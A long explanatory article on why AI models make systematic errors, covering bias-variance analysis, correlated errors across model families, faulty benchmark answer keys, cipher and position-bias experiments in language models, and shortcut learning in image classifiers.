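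On every task, error-incoherence was higher for questions on which the models reasoned longer. Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, though about as accurate. This controls for question difficulty, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the incoherence. For some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer, while a long one can support several.

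Model size had a less consistent effect. On easy MMLU questions, error-incoherence fell as Qwen3 models got larger. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed much the same pattern on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise.

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, and the bias did not change. Averaging can therefore both identify errors that come from variance and reduce them, at least where a user can ask again. It can't help once an agent has taken an irreversible action, such as permanently deleting a file.

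The bias that remains could come from any of the five sources. Hägele and colleagues set the irreducible error to zero, which assumes that the answer key has no mistakes. If the key is wrong and the model consistently gives the true answer, their measure counts all of its error as bias. They also never retrained the models, so their measure can't distinguish an error caused by one particular training sample from one that every retrained copy would share. The result also depends on how much randomness the tester allows. With random sampling off and the prompt fixed, a model normally repeats its answer, so nearly all of its error counts as bias.

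Hägele and colleagues say the bias can in principle be split further, into how far the model falls short of its training objective and how far that objective falls short of what the developers wanted. Developers can repair the second part by changing the training signal. The researchers did not measure the two parts, but they believe the second was negligible in their tasks.

The "Hot Mess" paper's wider conclusion is that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. A forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, disputes this, objecting that a model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent although it hardly ever makes mistakes. The post also calls the results on model size mixed at best and says they don't support predictions about much more capable systems.

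In the comments under the post, one co-author acknowledged that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, apologised for the paper's hasty blog post but defended the paper itself. He said that two of the three experimental settings showed a robust rise in incoherence with intelligence. However, one of those two is a survey in which five people ranked animals, institutions and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, which is weak evidence about model errors. The other is an artificial task. He has much more evidence for his claim about the length of reasoning.

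Another reply, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the variance has at least three causes, each with its own remedy. That seems likely, so scattered errors also need to be diagnosed when averaging them out is impractical.

### Comparing the model with an ideal learner

When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, developers can check whether the best possible learner would also give it, given the same data. Suppose that in the mushroom app's training region the edible species is nine times as common as the poisonous one, and that a pale ring on the stem appears three times as often in photos of the poisonous one. For a photo with a ring, Bayes' rule gives odds of $9:3$, or three to one, in favour of the edible species. An ideal learner that must choose one species therefore chooses the edible one, and on a quarter of these photos it mistakes a poisonous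 mushroom for an edible one.

Suppose another photo shows a cup at the base of the stem, a feature 90 times as common in the poisonous species. The odds become $9:90$, or ten to one for "poisonous". If the app still labels the mushroom "edible", it makes an error that the ideal learner would not. A developer can therefore vary the strength of the evidence and see where the app changes its answer. The ideal learner switches to "poisonous" when the evidence favours that species by a factor of nine. If the app switches only at a factor of a hundred, it gives too much weight to how common each species is.

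The ideal answer also depends on the scoring. Suppose calling a poisonous mushroom edible loses 100 points and the opposite mistake loses one. For the photo with the ring, answering "edible" then loses 25 points on average and answering "poisonous" loses 0.75, so the ideal learner now says "poisonous". If the developers trained the app to count both mistakes equally, they can correct its answer by changing the scoring, but this would not make the two species distinguishable in that photo.

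An error can also come from a change in environment. In a forest where both species are equally common, a mushroom with the ring is three times as likely to be poisonous as edible. An app that still labels it "edible" is giving the ideal answer for the forest it learned in.

Nobody knows the exact frequencies for real photographs or text, but researchers can make the data themselves. Hägele and colleagues trained small language models to imitate a program that walks step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The program's next step depends only on its position, so an ideal learner would make no errors beyond rounding, and any larger error comes from the model or its training. They generated 20,000 walks and trained models with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, which suggests that size was one of the limits on accuracy.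 Bias also fell faster than variance as size increased, so the remaining error was mostly inconsistency between walks from different starting points.

With natural data, a developer can check whether a person or another model gets the answer right from the same input. One success shows that the input held enough information, provided the successful model had not memorised the answer. If they all fail, the input may lack the information, or they may all lack the same skill. With limited training data, there may be no unique ideal learner, because learners with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same examples.

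### Changing one thing at a time

A more direct test is to retrain the model with a single change. Developers can correct the labels and keep the architecture, or keep the labels and let the app process photos at full size. Suppose they train all four combinations and get these error rates on the poisonous species:

| | Old labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken photos | 30% | 28% |
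| Full-size photos | 29% | 4% |

The app needed both corrected labels and larger photos, so a developer who made only one of these changes would wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered. A fair comparison also requires several training runs for each combination of labels and photo size, since a difference of two points could be due to random variation in training.

Retraining a large language model from scratch costs too much for most researchers, so they usually vary the later stages of training. In cross-tuning, for example, they fine-tune two base models on each other's instruction data and see whether a bias follows the data or stays with the base model. Others vary the architecture instead, training different architectures on the same recall task.

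Comparing differently trained models doesn't isolate the effect of training if the models are also tested differently. Hägele and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen3 with the same architecture: base models, models trained to follow instructions, and reasoning models. Accuracy rose more steeply with size in the reasoning models than in the instruction-trained ones. But the reasoning models wrote out their steps before answering, while the testers read the other versions' choices directly from the probabilities of the options. Part of the steeper rise may therefore come from extra computation while answering.

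Fixing an error through training doesn't show what caused it. If extra training on 10,000 photos of a poisonous species stops an app from misidentifying it, the developers know that training can remove the error. The original cause could still be the labels, the rarity of the species in the first data set, or a design that needs unusually many examples.

### Comparing model families

People who can't retrain a model can still look for the source of an error by comparing the model with others. If only one company's models make the error, the question alone can't be the cause. If every model makes it, the task may be the cause, though this is weaker evidence.

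Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if each had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

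Models from the same company agreed more, by about two percentage points on the first set and seven on the second. Sharing a base architecture added almost eight points on the second set. More accurate models also agreed more. Kim and colleagues estimate that, on the first set, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of their shared errors. This rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

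Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more refined measure. They start with the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Call the average of this over all questions $c_{\text{obs}}$. They then work out the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ to expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, and calculate

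$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two models each give the right option a probability of 0.7 on average, on questions with four options. Unrelated models would agree on the right option with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ and on a wrong one with probability $0.3 \times 0.3 / 3 = 0.03$, so the agreement expected by chance is $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.52$. If the observed agreement is 0.76, then $\kappa_p = 0.24/0.48 = 0.5$, meaning the models show half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

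Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared the mistakes of models within each group. They left out pairs from the same developer because one of those models may have learned from the other. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Some of this agreement could arise without shared training. Wrong options on an exam are rarely equally tempting, because exam writers often include the result of a common mistake. Suppose one wrong option attracts 75% of all errors, a second 15% and a third 10%. If two models err independently, they will choose the same wrong option with probability $0.75^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 \approx 0.60$. This matches the average that Kim and colleagues found on the first set, so that level of agreement doesn't prove that the errors have a common origin.

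The differences between pairs are harder to explain this way, because all the models answered the same questions. In Kim and colleagues' data, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection. Independent training is very unlikely to produce such a close match, so a common origin or a mistake in the records seems more plausible.

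Shared data is the other obvious explanation. Developers collect text from many of the same websites, so all of their models can pick up a false belief that is widespread there. A new architecture trained on the same text might learn it too. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, may not add much diversity. They also found that similarity rose more strongly with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, so post-training is one place to look for a cause. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers. To separate the effect of the data from that of the task, researchers would need models trained on text with little overlap, which developers seldom train.

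Errors in the answer key would produce the same trend. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of the questions and all good models answer those questions correctly. These questions make up a tenth of the errors of a model that scores 70%, but almost a third of the errors of one that scores 90%. As models improve, a larger share of the errors they have in common would be correct answers marked wrong.

Developers now often have one model mark another's answers, and shared errors affect this scoring too. A judge that shares an error with the model it marks will accept the wrong answer. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge the free-text answers of two other models. It marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% against 41%. Kim and colleagues found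 that judges generally overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

### Checking the norm

All of these tests count errors against some norm, so it makes sense to check first whether the answer key is right and whether the questions are a fair sample of the ones that matter.

The best-known dispute about sampling concerns overconfidence. In many experiments, people answered general-knowledge questions and were right less often than their stated confidence implied. Psychologists took this as a failure of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) suspected that the choice of questions was responsible. Suppose people are asked which of two cities is larger, and they know that cities with a top-league soccer team usually are. They may be 90% confident in answers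 based on that cue and, over all pairs of cities, may be right 90% of the time. But quiz writers tend to pick surprising pairs, on which the cue fails more often.

They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students were not overconfident on this representative sample. Their average confidence was about 71%, and they were right about 72% of the time. On 50 general-knowledge questions of the usual kind, the same students were about 67% confident but right only 53% of the time.

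Kahneman and Tversky objected that random sampling does not always have this effect. They cited an experiment in which Griffin and Tversky asked American students to compare randomly drawn pairs of states. When asked which state had the higher high-school graduation rate, the students were right about half the time, but their confidence averaged about two thirds. The gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller for questions about population. Griffin and Tversky argued that people tend to be more overconfident on hard questions, and that the German city questions had been easier than the general-knowledge ones.

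Both results can be true, because a biased selection of questions can create or inflate overconfidence, and people can also be overconfident on a fair selection. Tests of language models have the same selection problem when testers keep only the questions on which earlier models failed.

Answer keys can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. SWE-bench Verified, one of the tasks in Hägele and colleagues' study, takes its problems from real repairs to open-source software. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and automatic tests that it can't see decide whether it has succeeded. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each candidate problem to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that the company's model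 o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems.

Most of the faulty tests were too narrow. In 35.5% of the problems examined, they rejected working solutions that differed in some detail from the original repair. In one case, the tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model could fix the fault completely and still fail because it chose another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests also covered two others the original programmer had repaired at the same time.

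OpenAI examined only problems that o3 had trouble with, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of the 138 problems examined is 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of these 82 would score about 84%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the remaining error lay in the tests. When a model fails because it can't guess a function's name, repeated runs make the failure look like a stable bias. Other models fail the same tests, so comparing model families makes the task look hard.

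Training can remove errors of this kind without making the model a better programmer. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the description did not spell out, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced it. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the problem text for some of the tasks, because its training had included those problems.

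In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. In a comment on a forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one reader reported checking the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests demanded the exact names that the original programmers had used. Even the lower estimate is large enough to distort a comparison between strong models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models got credit for solutions they had copied from the projects' own change histories.

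## Why do language models err on unlikely answers and on the middle of long texts?

Developers could save a lot of work if they knew in advance where a model was likely to make systematic errors. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes predicting these errors from the problem the model was trained to solve. Biologists reason about animals in the same way. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, so a biologist would expect them to have a good memory for places. In tests, they do better than scrub jays, which are related but depend much less on buried seeds.

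A base model is trained to predict the next word, so McCoy and colleagues expected the statistics of its training text to affect its answers even in tasks where those statistics are irrelevant. They predicted that models would do worse on tasks that rarely appear in text and when the right answer is an improbable piece of text. They also expected improbable inputs to cause errors, but less often than improbable answers.

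This approach resembles the ecological account, except that researchers can count what a model's environment contains. McCoy and colleagues counted how often various tasks appear in C4, a public collection of web text, as a stand-in for the training data of OpenAI's models. They left out post-training, reasoning that next-word prediction takes up far more of a model's training.

### Rare tasks and improbable answers

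McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, on eleven tasks. Most of the tasks have one right answer that a simple procedure can find, so there is little room to dispute what counts as an error.

A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" There are 25 possible shifts, and decoding any of them means counting back that number of letters. The prompt always gave the shift and an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with any other shift.

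Those three shifts are also the most common in C4. A shift of 1 is the easiest to explain, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Difficulty can't account for the pattern, because GPT-4 got only 2% of sentences right with a shift of 2, which should be no harder than a shift of 3. Accuracy doesn't follow frequency exactly, however, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from C4.

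Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Translate English into Pig Latin | 39% | Translate it into an invented variant | 13% |

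GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), so it did not simply have trouble sorting backwards. Mentions of these two orders are about equally common in C4, whereas alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order.

McCoy and colleagues tested the effect of improbable answers by keeping the task the same and changing the sentence the model had to produce. They took 100 sentences from a news site and made a less probable set by replacing some words with grammatical but unlikely ones. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They shuffled the words of these sentences to make a third, very improbable set.

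| Task | GPT-4 on the news sentences | GPT-4 on the shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

These percentages count whole sentences, so the gaps look larger than they would for single words. If a sentence had twelve words and GPT-4 decoded each one independently, it would need to get about 95% of the words right to get 51% of the sentences right, and about 84% to get 13%. In the article task, the input becomes unlikely along with the answer, so the effect of the answer's probability alone is less certain. The effect was also small in at least one task, where GPT-4 joined the first letters of words and was right 76% of the time if they spelled a common word and 67% if they spelled a rare one.

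Improbable inputs reduced accuracy less than improbable outputs did, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the cipher instead of decoding them, it was right 21% of the time for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference between the two.

The best evidence comes from sentences in which one word was wrong for the context but spelled much like the expected word. McCoy and colleagues encoded "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". It also turned "otters" into "others" and "beige" into "big". On sentences like these, both models produced the expected word more often than the encoded one, so the errors had a predictable direction. The same behaviour would be useful for correcting typing mistakes.

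With rare shifts, GPT-4's answers had little to do with the input. For a shift of 10, turning its answer into the right one took 68.4 single-letter changes on average, compared with 3.4 for a shift of 13. Several of its answers were famous sentences, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. But some errors don't fit the explanation. GPT-4 once decoded "decision" as the much rarer word "decryption", probably because the instructions mentioned ciphers.

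### When should a decoder ignore what it reads?

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of improbable answers with Bayes' rule. For a given input,

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

The last factor, the prior, is how probable the output is as a piece of text. In a cipher with a known shift, only one sentence could have produced the input, so $P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$ is zero for every other sentence and the prior makes no difference. But a trained network only approximates this factor. If its estimate is above zero for several sentences, the prior helps to decide between them. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's answers should look as if it computed the two factors separately, not that it actually does.

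A small example shows when it pays to rely on the prior. A decoder has to choose between a common word, such as "own", and a rare one, such as "owl". Its reading of the letters points to the correct word 80% of the time, and the common word is the right answer in 90% of cases. Out of a thousand cases, the readings come out like this:

| | Reads the common word | Reads the rare word |
|---|---|---|
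| Common word is right (900 cases) | 720 | 180 |
| Rare word is right (100 cases) | 20 | 80 |

A decoder that follows its readings gets 720 + 80 = 800 cases right, or 80%. One that always answers with the common word gets 90%. The common word is the better answer even when the reading points to the rare word, because it is right in 180 of those 260 cases. But always giving the common word scores 0% on the rare words, compared with 80% for following the readings. A tester who used equal numbers of common and rare words would therefore prefer the decoder that follows its readings, by 80% to 50%.

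If the reading accuracy rises to 99%, the decoder reads the rare word in 108 cases and is right in 99 of them. Trusting the reading now gives 99% accuracy on both common and rare words, so the conflict disappears. This happens once the reading accuracy passes 90%, the share of the common word.

The decoder, unlike the forecaster who relies on clouds, can improve without new information, because the letters of a cipher determine the answer and the irreducible error is zero. A learner that reads the letters poorly is most accurate overall when it relies on the prior, even though this causes errors on rare words. Developers could train it to follow its readings instead, but it would then get 180 more common words wrong for every 80 more rare words it got right. If they can teach it to read better, it can improve on rare words without getting worse on common ones.

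Researchers can also look for a prior by removing the evidence. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and measured how much probability each model assigned to every possible shift. The strings were equally compatible with all shifts, but every model assigned some shifts more probability than others. Google's Gemma 3 4B assigned much more probability to one shift than to the rest, perhaps because of Caesar's cipher, while Meta's Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts.

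Such a preference can be correct in the training environment, since some shifts are more common in text. But the models' preferences differed so much that they probably don't all match the frequencies in web text. The experiment also didn't measure whether these preferences cause errors when the string has a meaning.

### Do reasoning models still make these errors?

The decoder example suggests that a model that works through a cipher letter by letter should depend less on its prior. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

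Rare tasks caused o1-preview much less trouble. It joined the first letters of words correctly 100% of the time and the second letters 99.9% of the time. Scores this high can't reveal much of a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted them better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded shift ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did better with 13, the common shift, when the answer was improbable.

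o1-preview was still less accurate when the correct answer was improbable. When letters were shifted by 13, it decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable ones. It also wrote more hidden reasoning for improbable answers than for probable ones in all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues compared the two. Even where its accuracy was nearly the same on a common task and a rare one, as with joining the first letters of words and joining the second letters, it used far more tokens on the rare one.

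So o1-preview behaved like a better but still imperfect decoder. McCoy and colleagues suggest that its reasoning steps, being generated text, also lean towards probable wording, or that the model is biased towards chains of reasoning that end in a plausible answer. They could test neither idea because they had no access to the reasoning. The comparison with GPT-4 also cannot separate the effect of new training from that of extra computation at answering time. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting models run code, which would decode a cipher regardless of how probable the answer is.

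No full repeat of these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026 seems to have appeared. The closest is a test in *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a study of how to write better prompts. *Strategy-Induct* tested models on all 25 shifts, with 25 single seven-letter words to decode for each. When the prompt just asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o decoded 80% of the words and Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44%. The reasoning model o3-mini decoded 98% at its highest effort. Even if it made no mistakes on the three common shifts, it must have averaged about 98% on the other 22, so its accuracy barely depended on how common the shift was.

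However, single words are easier than sentences, and Chen and colleagues used only words from the most probable group, so their test can't show whether improbable answers still cause errors. Some evidence on this comes from GPT-4o, an older model than o1-preview that doesn't reason at length before answering. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and other models handled English words in shift ciphers better than nonsense words. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed level from the first character to the third only for English words with a shift of 3, which suggests that it had memorised some of these encodings.

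Training and extra computation have mostly closed the gap between reasoning models' performance on rare and common tasks. o1-preview still performed much worse when the correct answer was improbable, and it's unclear how much of that gap remains. These findings apply to tasks where the input determines the answer. For a question about a rare fact, the model can rely only on what it learned in training.

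### The middle of a long text

When a model answers a question about a document in its input, the input also determines the answer, as long as the document contains it. Yet language models have tended to miss information in the middle of long inputs. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes how a team led by Liu discovered this in 2023. The team gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5 and Claude did well when it was near the beginning or the end, and much worse when it was in the middle. Their accuracy plotted against position formed a U, as people's does when they recall a list of words.

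Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, argue that the U-shaped curve is an adaptation to training, where predicting some text requires a model to use everything that came before and predicting other text requires only the last few words. To test this, they trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a model with the design of Llama 3.2 1B from scratch, using only lists of 64 random nouns.

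In one task, free recall, the model had to repeat the entire list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In the other, running span, it had to repeat only the last $n$ words, with $n$ drawn at random from 1 to 7. The last word was part of every answer, the seventh from the end was part of one in seven, and earlier words were never needed. A third group of models did both tasks for each list.

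Models trained on free recall alone recalled almost every word and usually started their answers at the beginning of the list. Those trained on running span alone were best at recalling the words nearest the end. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks produced the U-shaped pattern, recalling the two ends of the list better than the middle. The Llama model trained on both recalled nearly every word, but started its answers from either end.

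Salvatore and colleagues got a similar result with a task closer to ordinary pretraining, in which the model saw part of a sequence again and had to fill in what followed. When they sampled the whole sequence evenly but also tested late positions more often, GPT-2 showed a marked U-shaped curve and Llama a slight one.

The data can explain why these models did well at the end of the list, since the combined training tested the last words more often. But it tested the first words as often as the middle ones, so the data alone can't explain why the models recalled the first words better. To see whether the architecture was a cause, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which takes in a list one item at a time, also favoured the beginning. T5, whose encoder can use the words on both sides of each position, recalled all positions about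 equally well and was equally likely to start anywhere.

This suggests that reading in one direction favours early words. But T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways too, and Salvatore and colleagues didn't train it on the combination of tasks that had produced the U-shaped pattern.

Salvatore and colleagues also examined attention sinks. Each layer of a transformer has several components, called attention heads, that set how much each token draws on the others. Many heads give most of their weight to the first token, even when it carries little meaning, and researchers call such a token a sink. Salvatore and colleagues measured the average attention that the first token received from all positions, and disrupted attention in the layers where this average exceeded 0.8.

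In free recall, accuracy fell most for the first word but also dropped across the rest of the list. In running span, accuracy hardly changed. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models no longer showed a U-shaped accuracy curve and recalled less overall. Disrupting attention to any other position reduced recall only for nearby words.

The sinks therefore seem to help a model retrieve words from the whole list, and the advantage of the first word is a side effect. Removing them to get rid of the U-shaped curve would make recall worse. The intervention was crude, though, because it disrupted whole layers, which may have other functions besides maintaining a sink.

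### What the architecture contributes

Examining a network before training is a more direct way to separate the effects of architecture from those of data. In GPT-2 and similar models, causal masking lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Each layer also has a residual connection, which adds the layer's output to the token's existing representation instead of replacing it. The model predicts the next word from the last token, so an earlier token's influence on the prediction depends on how much it contributes to that last token.

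Take a text of three tokens and an untrained network, which gives equal weight to every token it may use. After one layer without residual connections, each token makes up a third of the last one. In the second layer, the last token averages the three results of the first. One of them consists entirely of token 1, another is half token 1, and the last is one third token 1. Its share is now

$$\tfrac13\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13\right) = \tfrac{11}{18} \approx 61\%.$$

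If half of each token instead passes through unchanged, as with residual connections of equal weight, the last token keeps much more of itself.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, masking only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, masking only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Even this tiny network has a U. Chowdhury derives the general case. With masking only and $H$ layers, a token that stands a fraction $x$ of the way through a long text has an influence proportional to

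$$\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1}.$$

For two layers, this value is about 4.6 at 1% of the way through the text, 0.7 at the halfway point and 0 at the end. Residual connections then add a spike at the last token.

Chowdhury checked this on a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights and a text of 2,048 tokens, by calculating how strongly a small change at each position would affect the final output. The results formed a U-shaped curve, as they did for GPT-2. Removing the untrained Qwen2's rotary position embeddings, which many engineers had blamed for the effect, left the curve almost unchanged. These embeddings are a common method of encoding word order and tend to favour nearby words. A fully pretrained Qwen2 still had the broad U, with added spikes where one document ended and another began.

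Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, reached a compatible conclusion by studying trained models. Masking increases the influence of early tokens, while residual connections and position encodings that give nearby words more weight increase the influence of recent ones. They compared their predictions with the measured influence of each position in 30 combinations of models and data sets. The average mismatch was 0.09, against 0.62 for an earlier theory that left out residual connections and predicted that the first token would have nearly all the influence.

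These studies measure influence, though, and a model can correctly retrieve a fact from a position with little influence. Chowdhury says that the measure does not give retrieval accuracy. Herasimchyk and colleagues don't claim that every such model must have a U-shaped influence curve, and *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) adds that masking and residual connections produce one only under further conditions.

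Salvatore and colleagues' Llama model has the same masking and residual connections as GPT-2 but recalled the middle almost perfectly. The architecture makes the middle harder to use, but whether errors follow depends on the training and on how capable the model is. This result also casts doubt on their description of the U-shaped recall pattern as an optimal adaptation. The pattern may be the best that a small GPT-2 can do, but the task doesn't require it, since a better learner got nearly the whole list right.

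### Do current models still lose the middle?

Developers can reduce the effect without changing the architecture. Chowdhury mentions a 2024 method by Hsieh and colleagues that estimates how much attention each position gets regardless of its content, and subtracts that amount. Models then used the middle of their input significantly better, with no new training data.

More training on long texts helps as well. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) follows the base model Hunyuan-A13B during such training. Researchers hid a fact at different depths in a text and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer. In texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, perplexity was especially high when the fact was 30% to 80% of the way through. As training continued, perplexity fell substantially for facts in the middle, so at least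 part of the error came from too little training on long texts.

There seems to be no published test of the frontier models of 2026 that moves a single fact step by step through a long text. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran a related test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the kind of file of standing instructions that programming agents read at the start of each session. McMillan put one instruction, to begin every function with a certain comment, at one of five positions from the top to the bottom of a 250-line file, and ran 50 sessions for each position.

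The position made no detectable difference, although the experiment was large enough to have a 99% chance of detecting a change of ten percentage points. However, a Bayesian analysis didn't positively support the absence of an effect. A file of 250 lines is also short compared with the texts on which Hunyuan-A13B had trouble, and following a standing instruction is a different task from finding a fact. The amount of code the agent had already written did matter. Each additional function in a session lowered the odds that the agent would add the comment by about 5.6% on average, though the decline was uneven and varied with the programming task.

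## Why do image classifiers rely on misleading cues?

When GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own", it relied on a pattern that had usually given the right answer in its training text. Image classifiers make similar errors. A network may learn to recognise cows by the grass they stand on and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. To make a standard test, developers usually set aside a random part of an image collection and train the network on the rest. If the cows stand on grass in both parts, the test doesn't distinguish a network that recognises cows from one that recognises grass. Overfitting is easier to catch because it causes errors on the test images.

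Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated a shortcut by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Position and shape predicted the label equally well in the training images, so the network could not have learned from them that shape was the intended cue. The architecture also mattered, because a convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut.

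A program that detected pneumonia in X-rays also relied on misleading cues. It did well at the hospitals that had supplied its training scans and surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and its predictions partly reflected how common pneumonia was there.

### Grass, sand and shape

Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels on equal numbers of images of each. The background, grass or sand, identifies the animal in 95% of the images, while the network can identify it by shape in 90%. A person could identify the animal by shape nearly every time, so the 90% reflects how well this network recognizes shapes, not how much information the shapes contain.

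A learner that can use only one cue picks the background, much as the take-the-best heuristic uses the most valid cue available. Suppose a tester then reverses the association, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels stand on grass.

| Rule | Training images | Reversed backgrounds | Uninformative backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by background | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Go by shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |

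The learner's score falls to 5%. If the developers retrain it on images whose background is uninformative, it relies on shape and scores 90% everywhere, including on the original images, where it used to score 95%.

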